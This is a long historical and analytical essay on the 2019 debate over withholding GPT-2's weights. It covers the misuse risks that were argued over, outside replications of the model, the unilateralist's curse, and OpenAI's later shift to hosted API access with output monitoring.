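OpenAI's other reason for withholding the model was to start a habit before the stakes rose. In August, it predicted that the problems of large models would grow. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended this reasoning in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. He called GPT-2 "a good toy example, with real implications", and wanted researchers to work out their expectations on cases like it before harder ones arrived. He didn't think researchers could regulate themselves for ever, because if something is legal and profitable, some organisation will eventually do it.

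This argument persuaded Connor Leahy not to publish his copy of GPT-2. He had two conversations before making the decision, which Shevlane interviewed him about. In one, Jack Clark of OpenAI told Leahy more about possible misuse, with examples from Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risk more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing.

Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, told Leahy that he didn't expect the model itself to do much harm. He wanted laboratories building far more powerful systems to feel free to take their time over safety, and he saw OpenAI's caution as a step towards that norm. Leahy changed his mind at once. He described the existing norm as "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and he didn't want to be remembered as the first to break the new one.

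Shlegeris's argument doesn't depend on GPT-2 being harmful. But it would also justify withholding almost any model, and its predicted benefits were too far in the future for anyone to check in 2019.

Opponents agreed that the decision might set a precedent, and this worried them. EFF feared that private laboratories would take it as permission to publish less, and that a shared field of research would become more like an arms race between large companies. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Zelikman, supported the decision but was sad about the hobbyists who could have built new applications on GPT-2.

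### A small step or a large one

Some researchers thought GPT-2 was too ordinary to hold back. One joked on Twitter that its perplexity on a standard test was 0.8 lower than the previous record, "So it's dangerous now." Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives a text of n words the probability p(x), then:

perplexity = p(x)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every word in a text a probability of 1 in 18 would have a perplexity of 18. GPT-2 scored 17.48 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, improving on the previous record of 18.3 by less than 5%.

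Zelikman replied that the previous record holder had trained on that collection, whereas GPT-2 had not trained on it specifically. He preferred LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a longer passage, on which the best perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6. But in the table in OpenAI's announcement, the share of LAMBADA words predicted exactly rose only from 59.2% to 63.2%. GPT-2 therefore looks like a huge advance by one measure and a modest one by the other, and neither measures whether a reader would believe a fake review.

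Howard agreed that GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an earlier model, but thought the critics were missing the point. Every layperson he had spoken to about it was amazed. He also argued that the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that it is possible. If he was right, OpenAI gave away much of what mattered when it published its paper and samples, even though it withheld the weights.

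### Researchers who had to wait

OpenAI let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement. Researchers outside the company couldn't try it, and some complained publicly that reporters had known about the work before other scientists. EFF pointed out that OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of possible misuses, with no risk assessment that anyone else could check. EFF wanted academics to have the full model, and doubted that any organisation could judge the effects of its own work objectively.

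In the case for wider access, a postdoctoral researcher told Shevlane that a model's good and bad uses become clear only when many people try things out. A doctoral student at Berkeley agreed, but said that open study would also reveal whether people could misuse the model, "and at that point, it's too late".

Sharing the model with selected researchers avoids some of this difficulty, but OpenAI's four partnerships fell far short of the access that EFF wanted.

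### Publicity and "too dangerous to release"

Many researchers suspected that OpenAI was advertising. In 2019 the company was moving away from being a non-profit and raising money, and university researchers already resented how well company laboratories marketed their papers. Shevlane explains that OpenAI could hardly have avoided this suspicion, because a laboratory that withholds a model over a new and risky ability must say that the ability is new, and other researchers hear this as a claim for credit.

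Zelikman thought the publicity was useful. He argued that new laws need public attention, and that refusing to release a model attracts more attention than announcing a months-long delay.

People often say that OpenAI called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but those words do not appear in its February post. They seem to come from the headline of a Guardian story published the same day, Hern's *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release* (2019), which continued "say creators". The phrase became firmer as others repeated it:

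- Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release* reproduced the opening of the story, which said that OpenAI was not releasing its research publicly, although the company had published a paper and a small model.
- The next day, Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be “too dangerous to release”* (2019) put the words in quotation marks, which made them look like OpenAI's own.
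- TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* dropped the "may be".

The headline reasonably summarized OpenAI's worry, since the company was withholding the model because of possible misuse. But the headline left out OpenAI's doubt about whether the decision was right.

According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, researchers ended up arguing about exaggerated news coverage instead of about releasing models or detecting fake text. OpenAI bears some responsibility, because it had given journalists early access and hand-picked samples. But its warning could still have been correct even if the company gained from the publicity.

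### Photoshop and public awareness

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford and an editor at The Gradient, made the best-known case for release in that magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout.

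Zhang expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text, as they had of edited photographs. Stalin had his enemies erased from photographs when few people knew photographs could be altered. Photoshop later put the same ability on ordinary computers, and Zhang argued that society survived because everyone had heard of it. He accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one.

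Zhang also thought that none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for direct misuse. He pointed out that a prompt about English-speaking unicorns makes nonsense harder to notice, because absurd sentences fit an absurd story. He later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples, and that the right ones were much closer in quality to those OpenAI had picked.

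In his reply, Zelikman argued that text differs from pictures because people communicate almost everything through language, while pictures usually just support the words. He thought people could adapt only by giving something up. If websites checked everyone's identity, people would lose their anonymity, and some would sell their verified accounts. Trusting only friends, and the people those friends trust, would create echo chambers and make open forums unworkable. Longer posts would be harder to fake for a while, but few people want to write at length every time they comment.

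The comparison with Photoshop also fits fake consensus badly because the deception depends on the number of comments. If readers learn to assume that half of all comments are fake, an operator can offset this by posting twice as many.

Later evidence counts against Zhang's prediction. ChatGPT had been famous for two years when the Zurich researchers tested AI comments on Reddit, yet users of a forum devoted to careful argument still changed their views in response to comments from invented people.

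### Releasing a generator to build defences

Rowan Zellers, the lead author of Grover, thought defenders needed the generator itself. He wrote in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019) that his team had made the code and smaller models public and had given the largest model to more than 30 research teams that applied for it.

Zellers gave three reasons for releasing Grover. First, he thought the danger was limited for now, because Grover and GPT-2 could not write news as well as people and propagandists would need a lot of labour to keep the text on message. Second, such models were easy to copy. Training the largest Grover cost $35,000, and he expected a serious adversary to spend more on a better model. Third, researchers could not study attacks properly without the weights. Grover had also proved useful as a detector, recognising news stories by GPT-2 with 96% accuracy without being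 trained on GPT-2's text.

OpenAI replied partly through what it published. Its sample outputs let people work on detection without the model's weights, and its RoBERTa detector showed that a good detector need not be built from the generator. Its policy staff also thought AI researchers overestimated how much of the problem was technical.

Shevlane asked Zellers in an interview why releasing a generator and a detector together was any safer than handing out 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that nobody should give everyone machine guns, but said researchers should be able to examine them. Shevlane answers that studying how a weapon works doesn't always reveal a defence. Zellers accepted that detectors would help only if platforms used them and the public cared whether news was real.

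His argument about keeping text on message also applies much less to spam than to propaganda. A page in a link farm has no message to convey, so generated text can fill it even if it drifts off topic.

Zellers was unhappy that his team had made up its own rules for sharing Grover, since another team with a larger model might choose different ones. He suggested that researchers first upload potentially dangerous work with only a small model, and that reviewers then vote on whether to publish the full one.

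### When publication helps attackers more

Both sides repeatedly drew on computer security, OpenAI for its term for delayed disclosure and critics for its argument for openness. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first objected to OpenAI's decision because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one later in 2019, he wrote that they did carry risks and that researchers therefore needed open access to them, as in computer security.

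In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether lessons from computer security apply to AI. Their framework compares how much a publication helps people who want to do harm with how much it helps people trying to prevent it.

How much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to use a published model but not enough skill or money to build their own. Suppose 1,000 people want to send spam with a text generator. Ten could train one themselves, another 190 could run a published one, and the other 800 could do neither. Publishing the weights helps the 190, and also helps the 800 if someone then builds an easy-to-use website around the model.

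Attackers can also use research on defenses. Zellers's team found that when they discarded the articles Grover's detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Retraining the detector on many of these articles solved the problem, but a public detector would still let attackers screen their text before posting it.

For defenders, the framework asks:

- Would they have discovered the knowledge, or noticed the danger, without the publication?
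- How many more people will work on a solution because of it?
- Does an effective solution exist?
- How hard is it to put that solution in place everywhere?

Software flaws usually score well on the last two questions, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and an automatic update then installs it on millions of computers. Flaws in locks score badly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to stop using master keys, which would have required owners to replace locks one building at a time.

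Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles the locks, because it exploits useful habits that are hard to give up. In one case, criminals used software to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. People can't easily stop recognising one another by voice, or stop relying on written reviews and messages from strangers.

EFF had also observed that no vendor could fix the problem, and concluded that OpenAI should tell the public more. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication helps defenders less when a problem has no easy fix. Both can be right if the public needs to be warned about the model but does not need its weights. EFF's stronger claim, that academics needed the full model, depends on how much their research with it would have improved defences.

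Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also addresses the argument that someone else will publish the model anyway. They recommend that researchers disregard this argument and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every laboratory could justify publishing by pointing to the others. This approach makes sense for choosing a norm, but it doesn't show how much a single laboratory achieves by withholding a model while others publish.

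They tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research that could be misused would harm security more than help it. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of open research, such as faster scientific progress, which formed a large part of Zhang's case. So even if they are right about security, Zhang could still be right that the model should be released.

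### The misuses one by one

Withholding the 1.5-billion-parameter weights could hinder a particular misuse only if poor writing was limiting that misuse and the largest model wrote noticeably better text for it than the models already available. Most of the debate, however, treated misuse as one problem.

| Misuse | What worked without the largest model | What the largest model might have added |
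|---|---|---|
| Link-farm pages | Spinning software, or any model that wrote a different text each time | Almost nothing, since nobody reads the pages |
| Sites meant for search visitors | Grover, which filled Fractl's blog | Longer articles that stayed on their subject |
| Bulk spam | One human-written template for millions of messages | More convincing variations of the template |
| Tailored phishing | Messages written or checked by a person | Fewer bad drafts to throw away |
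| Fake reviews | The 124-million model, fine-tuned on real reviews | Reviews that matched a particular product better |
| Short bot comments | The 124-million model, fine-tuned on real comments | Less need for fine-tuning, and fewer bad drafts |

The largest model could even have been a worse choice for link farms than the smallest. It has about 12 times as many parameters and needs roughly 12 times as much computing for each word. A spammer whose pages only had to get past a duplicate filter would have had little reason to pay for the extra computing.

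A better version of GPT-2 wouldn't have helped bulk spammers much, because writing was such a small part of their costs. It also wouldn't have made long scam conversations possible, since all four versions had the same limit on length.

The smallest model was already good enough for Adelani and colleagues to generate reviews that fooled volunteers. A larger model might have written reviews that stuck more closely to the product, but only someone attacking one particular product would have needed that.

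Zelikman wanted OpenAI to withhold the model mainly because he expected GPT-2 to produce endless short, varied and realistic comments in support of any position, creating "the appearance of consensus where it doesn't exist". He predicted the danger well, but Weiss's Medicaid comments later that year showed that the smallest model could already do this.

The largest model would have saved Weiss some work. He read 2,082 comments to find 1,001 good ones, which would take almost six hours at ten seconds each. If the largest model had made 75% of the comments usable instead of 48%, he would have needed to read only about 1,335, saving about two hours. It might also have written passable comments on many subjects without fine-tuning, helping people who didn't know how to train a model. But those people would also have needed computers powerful enough to run it.

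The largest model had a clearer advantage in longer texts that nobody edited, such as fake news stories or full pages meant to hold a visitor's attention. Readers in Kreps and McCain's October test found its unedited stories more credible than those of the 355-million-parameter model. Most of that advantage was gone by August, when OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model. Kreps and McCain didn't test the smallest model, so nobody knows how large the gap was between February and May, when withholding probably mattered most.

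Better text could also have helped spammers get past simple detectors, since detecting generated text by counting words worked less well on the largest model's output than on the smallest's.

For fake reviews and short comments, OpenAI's decision to publish the smallest model in February mattered more than its decision to withhold the larger ones. Adelani and colleagues, Weiss, and the creator of NotRealNews all used the smallest version. Withholding it too would have delayed them until they trained their own model or another group released one, but spammers already had templates, spinning software and cheap human writers.

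Critics who thought that withholding the largest model would make little difference were mostly right about spam, search manipulation and fake consensus. But Zhang was wrong to conclude from flaws in page-long samples that GPT-2's text was not good enough to misuse. A fake comment can be much shorter than a page, and someone generating many comments can throw away the bad ones.

### Later judgements

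MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI, in its August 2019 account of the release, considered both the stages and the research partnerships worth repeating. Shevlane called the staged release a partial success. He estimated that it took about four to seven months before someone with bad intentions could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2.

In 2020 Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that within two years it would look "really, really odd" that laboratories had released everything as open source. The forecast was only half right, because the leading American companies withhold the weights of their strongest models but other developers still publish the weights of models that are only months behind.

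Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded its competitor Anthropic, was more critical of his own part. In issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2024) called his look back at GPT-2 a "cold eyed reckoning" with the time when "wild-eyed technologists" had made very confident claims about AI safety and policy. He still believed that the forecast harms would happen eventually, provided the forecasts rested on a good understanding of the technology. But he thought people in his field had a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms. Willison quotes his conclusion that this is "a big problem" for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policies.

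Spam fits this description. Language models did come to write a large share of it, but only years after GPT-2, when the models were much better.

Clark had supported government regulation of large models early on, but by 2024 he was more cautious about that too, warning that governments rarely give up powers once they have them. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT2, Five Years On*, he recommends pushing for a few ideas that would be good in any future instead of betting on one detailed forecast. He still supported the February 2019 proposal that governments track what AI systems can do. In another passage from the post, he writes that good facts seem to be a prerequisite for a sensible discussion, though they don't guarantee one.

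## Replication by outsiders and the later move to hosted access

Withholding a model limits access only until someone else publishes an equally good one. OpenAI's paper described how GPT-2 worked, and the February release included code for running it. To reproduce the largest version, an outsider still needed a similar collection of text, training code, technical skill and a great deal of computing power.

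The training text was on the public web, and OpenAI had explained that it came from pages linked on Reddit. Connor Leahy, the student who trained his own copy, told Shevlane that the published code was "basically 80% of what you need". The main expense was computing power, which Shevlane puts at $25,000 to $50,000, in line with Howard's February estimate of about $50,000 before any trial and error.

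Google often covered the cost of computing. Its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme lent researchers TPUs, its own AI processors, free of charge. Leahy, the Grover team, two students at Brown University and a team at Salesforce all trained their models on Google's machines. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, thought Google had a commercial motive. Code written for TPUs takes work to adapt to other processors, so people who built on these projects would probably keep using Google's, and companies would have to pay for them. NVIDIA, whose processors compete with TPUs, published its own code for training such models that August. Google and NVIDIA, both much larger than OpenAI, had reasons to make copying easier while OpenAI was trying to slow it down.

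### Leahy's copy

Leahy was studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich. He distrusted authority, assumed OpenAI was hoarding the model out of greed, and was attracted by the mystery around it. He had never used a TPU or trained a model like GPT-2. The processors Google first lent him had too little memory for the largest version, and he had more or less given up when Google's staff asked him for feedback. He mentioned he would need a "pod", a large cluster of TPUs, and they gave him one. He valued the computing he used at about $43,000.

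His technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, describes about 200 hours of work, most of it in April and May 2019. He spent €600 to €800 of his own money on collecting the text, testing the code and running experiments. The final training took around a week. He told Shevlane that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done it with the same hardware.

On 6 June, Leahy announced that he would publish his full-sized copy of GPT-2 on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already published two smaller models. One was slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version and, by his account, the largest GPT-2 model that anyone could download at the time.

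Leahy's main argument was that exposure to machine-written text would teach readers not to judge an idea by the number of comments supporting it. He invited objections and emailed OpenAI. By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark and a couple of GPT-2's authors, whom he described as "just dudes" rather than the behemoth he had imagined. He was still inclined to publish after the call, but Buck Shlegeris's argument about norms changed his mind. On 13 June he announced that he would not release the model.

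The same day, he published a short *Addendum* about the model's quality. OpenAI had helped him evaluate it, and the results were poor. The scores below are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Test | Largest GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (a standard collection of news text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

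Leahy admitted to several beginner's mistakes. He had let test data mix with the training data, which makes a model look better than it is, and he had used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand. He now thought his copy, with 1.5 billion parameters, was less dangerous as a text generator than OpenAI's smallest model, which had 124 million, though he didn't report a direct comparison.

Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right. Zellers thought the copy had needed more text and probably some different training settings, and that another month and more money would have made it much better. A published method can therefore omit small details that matter a great deal. OpenAI delayed Leahy by withholding its training code, though perhaps not for long, because Leahy also believed the faults would be easy to fix.

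Some online commenters concluded that Leahy's decision not to publish his model was purely symbolic, since anyone could already download a better one from OpenAI. In their view, refusing on principle was a more dignified ending than admitting that the project had failed. Leahy agreed that the decision was symbolic, but he also withheld the model because someone could have used it as a starting point and saved part of the cost of training a better one.

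Others defended Leahy's motives. He had invited criticism of his plan while he still believed his copy was as good as the original. If he had mainly wanted important people's approval, he could have given way after the friendly call with OpenAI, but he changed his mind only after hearing a different argument. Critics also said he should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum. That would have been more courteous, but Shlegeris said he would not have spoken to Leahy if the plan had stayed private.

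The decision can't have kept a useful tool from any spammer, so any effect it had was on what other researchers thought they should do.

### OpenGPT-2

Ten weeks later, on 22 August 2019, the graduate students Gokaslan and Cohen and their colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and released it for anyone to download, a step Leahy had decided against. OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter model two days earlier.

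Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen had no experience with language models either, but they started from the code that the Grover team had published in May and kept most of its settings. Like OpenAI, they collected pages linked from Reddit. They removed near-duplicates by comparing five-word sequences, then published their whole text collection, whereas OpenAI had withheld most of its own.

Their model's perplexities were similar to the original's on most tests. Shevlane describes it as generally slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version. The Grover code probably explains much of the difference from Leahy's result, because it gave the students settings that already worked for a model of this size. The Grover team had held back its own largest model, but publishing the code helped the students release an equivalent.

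Gokaslan and colleagues put the cost of training the model at about $50,000. The students had used around $500,000 worth of Google's computing time because they trained ten models with slightly different methods. They found that the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for less than $10,000.

The students gave three reasons for publishing:

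- Their work showed that a large number of people could copy GPT-2, so withholding it offered little protection.
- Large language models were the best available tools for recognising machine-written text, as Zellers had argued.
- Other researchers could build on the model and improve it.

The first reason applies strongly to governments and well-funded companies, but less to ordinary spammers. A reader commented that "you can too" was true only for people with half a million dollars to spare, a figure the post originally quoted. The students removed the figure because they thought it was misleading. But even $10,000 and a month of work would put off many people who would download a finished model. OpenAI's November detector weakened the second reason, since the detector did not need a generator like GPT-2.

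The students had emailed some of GPT-2's developers for technical advice but received no reply. They did not tell OpenAI's policy staff that they planned to publish. A conversation like Leahy's might not have changed their minds, because they wanted to show that delaying the release couldn't work. Google's staff knew about the project and asked only that the students release the model quietly, because they did not want headlines about Google handing out computing power for dangerous AI.

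### One release is enough

Most of the groups known to have built such models in 2019 held something back, at least for a while.

| Group | Largest model | What it did in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A copy of GPT-2 | Promised not to publish a bigger version before OpenAI did |
| Grover team | Similar in size to the largest GPT-2 | Published the largest version in September |
| Leahy | 1.5 billion parameters | Decided not to publish |
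| AI21 Labs, an Israeli company | A model similar to GPT-2 | Published only a 345-million version |
| NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | Published the training code but not the weights |
| Gokaslan and Cohen | 1.5 billion | Published in August |
| Salesforce | 1.6 billion | Published in September |

A few refusals achieve little if one group publishes. Suppose n groups have the model and each publishes it with probability p, without regard to the others. The chance that a single group holds back is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Therefore:

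chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each group independently has a 10% chance of releasing its model, the chance that at least one does is 41% for 5 groups, 65% for 10 and 88% for 20. To keep that chance below 10% with 10 groups, each group would need about a 99% chance of holding back.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when everyone means well, because the group that most underestimates the danger effectively decides for everyone. Suppose that publishing a model would do more harm than good, and that each of 10 groups independently has a 90% chance of judging this correctly. There is still a 65% chance that at least one group wrongly publishes.

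Groups can reduce the risk by treating one another's decisions not to publish as evidence that publishing may be a mistake. If five groups vote and publish only when at least three are in favour, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 41% to less than 1%. Leahy did something similar when he announced his plan weeks in advance and asked people to talk him out of it.

The formula assumes that the groups decide independently, but in 2019 they influenced one another. AI21 Labs thought OpenAI was exaggerating the risk, but followed its release policy out of respect for colleagues who had "thought hard about these issues". Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that NVIDIA had withheld its weights to avoid bad publicity. Such influence makes a release less likely than the formula predicts. After the first release, however, the other groups have less reason to wait. When the Grover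 team published its largest model in September, it pointed out that several other large models were already public.

Shevlane thinks companies found it easier to hold back than universities did. A company can review its researchers' papers and refuse permission to publish, and its lawyers and press officers have reason to worry about risky releases. A university department has little power to stop a student from putting a model online.

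The curse also applies only if publishing is a mistake. Gokaslan and Cohen believed that their model would help defenders. If they were right, everyone else was too cautious, and one independent group was enough to correct the error. The arithmetic doesn't show which side was right about GPT-2, but it does show that a laboratory can't count on a long delay once many groups can copy its work.

### GPT-3 behind a server

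OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and sold hosted access to it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. From June 2020, approved customers could send it text over the internet and receive a continuation, while the model stayed on OpenAI's servers. Programmers usually connect to such a service through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests automatically.

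According to Shevlane, the service began around January 2020 as an internal tool, because OpenAI's staff learned more about a model when more of them could try it. The researchers had wanted GPT-3 to attract less attention than GPT-2, so they delayed the paper by some months and made it, in Cameron's words, "a really big, dull paper", with no blog post. But in July, early users of the hosted service posted demonstrations of GPT-3 writing computer code, and the model became one of the most talked-about AI systems yet.

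OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, the model was too large for most people to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily. The commercial reason, which it listed first, would have given OpenAI a motive for hosted access even if nobody had feared misuse, though that doesn't make the safety reason false.

OpenAI said in the post that it would cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for "harassment, spam, radicalization, or astroturfing". By early 2022, its guidelines also treated search engine optimisation for articles and blogs as a risky use.

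Hosted access gave OpenAI controls it had lacked with GPT-2. Before a developer could launch a product built on GPT-3, OpenAI asked who would use it, how freely they could generate text and how the developer would prevent misuse. It could limit the length of the output or require a person to check it. After the launch, staff could ask for a test account to try the product. OpenAI also set quotas on how much text each customer could generate and, by default, showed probabilities for only the five most likely next words, presumably to make it harder for a rival to train a copy on the model's output.

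In March 2021, GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would have taken 37,500 people working eight hours a day. OpenAI therefore built monitoring programs that sorted the output automatically, including one that recognised political text and could help show whether somebody was generating election propaganda.

A case from April 2021 shows both a strength and a drawback of hosted access. OpenAI's monitoring found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. The company asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players then complained about their privacy and about false alarms, such as the filter flagging the phrase "8-year-old laptop". If the players had been running a downloaded model at home, OpenAI would not have seen the stories and could not have asked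 anyone to block them.

Shevlane explains the difference by comparing information with a tool. Someone who downloads a model has the information permanently and can use it for anything. Someone with hosted access can only operate the tool from a distance, and its owner can allow one use, forbid another and change the rules later. The staged release could not separate good uses from bad ones in this way, because holding back a larger GPT-2 kept it from poets as well as spammers.

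### What the provider can't see

OpenAI could read the text generated through its hosted service but often couldn't tell where people used it. In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write self-help articles and posted them as if a person had written them. He didn't have an account, so he persuaded a doctoral student to enter his prompts and send back the results. For each post he wrote a title, a summary and the first sentences, then picked the best of five to ten continuations and barely edited it.

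One of the posts, about feeling unproductive, reached the top of Hacker News. Porr stopped after two weeks because he had made his point. OpenAI had not intervened. He told Shevlane that nothing in the text could have shown it was misuse, since a blog post is an ordinary thing to ask for. He deceived readers by publishing the text without saying that a machine had written it.

The same difficulty applies to most of the misuses feared from GPT-2. A request for one restaurant review looks the same whether or not the customer has eaten there. A provider is more likely to notice someone who requests thousands of reviews, but that person can spread the requests over many accounts. Another doctoral student told Shevlane that it would be easy to pose as a researcher studying fake news and secretly run "a fake news factory on the side".

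Price would not have stopped them either. In February 2022, the largest GPT-3 model cost 2 cents per 1,000 word pieces (roughly 700 words), so generating a 100-word review cost about 0.3 cents.

### The interface OpenAI had warned about

In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy public interface could let unskilled people misuse language models. Seven months later, OpenAI launched an easy-to-use interface, at first for a limited group of customers. By early 2022, anyone in an approved country could open an account and use it.

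Hosted access removes the need for technical skill and introduces a supervisor. Whether this leads to less misuse than publishing the weights depends on how good the supervisor is. Take the earlier example of 1,000 people who want to send spam, of whom 10 could train a model themselves, 190 could run a published one and 800 could do neither. Publishing the weights helps the 190. An easy hosted service could help all 990 who can't train their own model, so it does better only if it stops more than about 81% of them:

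990 × (1 − 0.81) ≈ 190

That comparison makes published weights look better than they are, because other people soon build easy interfaces for them. Talk to Transformer, a site OpenAI did not control, did this for GPT-2 within months. Once such a site exists, the published model also helps all 990, so a hosted service does better if it stops anyone at all. OpenAI's decision to build a supervised interface was therefore consistent with its warning, as long as nobody published an equally good model.

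### How long the weights stayed private

Copying GPT-3 took much longer than copying GPT-2. GPT-2 generally fitted on one graphics processor, while GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which is expensive and technically difficult. Cameron expected OpenAI's lead to last "a year, at best". In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, Shevlane still knew of no open version.

Leahy was one of the people trying to replicate GPT-3. By then he was a leading member of EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteer researchers, and he argued that outsiders needed GPT-3's weights to study how such models work and how to make future ones safe. He still worried about the technology. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's work on GPT-3 was perhaps "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever", because it had shown other laboratories how much they could gain just by making models bigger.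 Once everyone knew that, he saw more benefit in letting independent researchers examine such models.

Google could not lend EleutherAI enough computing power this time. CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered its processors in exchange for help working out what hardware such models needed, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed deliveries. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. Downloadable models of GPT-3's full size followed later that year, including Meta's OPT-175B and BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers had built in an open collaboration.

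The cost of copying an older model kept falling. In 2024, Willison described a training run that reproduced the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20. The largest version, with 12 times as many parameters, would have cost considerably more, but the smallest had already proved good enough for fake reviews and comments.

Other companies also became more secretive after GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted models into six levels of access, from completely closed to completely open. Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's 2019 report and by then worked at Hugging Face, found that language models with fewer than 6 billion parameters tended to be open, while large companies mostly closed or restricted their more powerful ones. The timing doesn't prove that GPT-2 caused the change, since models were also becoming more expensive to train and more valuable to sell.

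Solaiman also noted that hosted access lets a provider track activity and limit how fast people use a model, but restricts outside research and leaves a few rich companies deciding what everyone else may do. In September 2020, OpenAI's programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants and was admitting very few. A staged release can also fail by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

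OpenAI (2024) defended hosted access in a submission to the American government, but also said that open models had a role. Its main example was a joint operation with Microsoft against hackers working for foreign states, who were using OpenAI's models to help with cyberattacks. The companies found the hackers and ended their access, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own computers. The example shows that a provider can cut off a user, but not that the attacks stopped, because the hackers could have switched to another model. OpenAI accepted that the abilities of the best models would eventually spread widely, and urged governments to prepare for this.

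### Release practice in 2026

By late 2026, the models anyone could download were far stronger than GPT-2 and only months behind the best closed ones. The largest needed more hardware than most people owned, but a much smaller one was enough for writing reviews and comments. Hosted access did little to prevent spam, because spammers who expected a provider to ban them could use a model that nobody supervised.

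A developer that publishes a model's weights can still try to limit what the model learns, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This would not prevent fake reviews, because a model that can write an honest review can also write a false one.

Laboratories still withhold models, but misuse of generated text is no longer their main worry. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could use the model to secure their software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

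Restricting Mythos resembles disclosing a software flaw much more closely than withholding GPT-2 did. An organisation that uses Mythos to find a flaw can fix its software before attackers have an equally good tool, whereas no software update in 2019 could have stopped readers from believing fake reviews. The time for making repairs is probably still short, since downloadable models follow the best closed ones within months, as they did with GPT-2.
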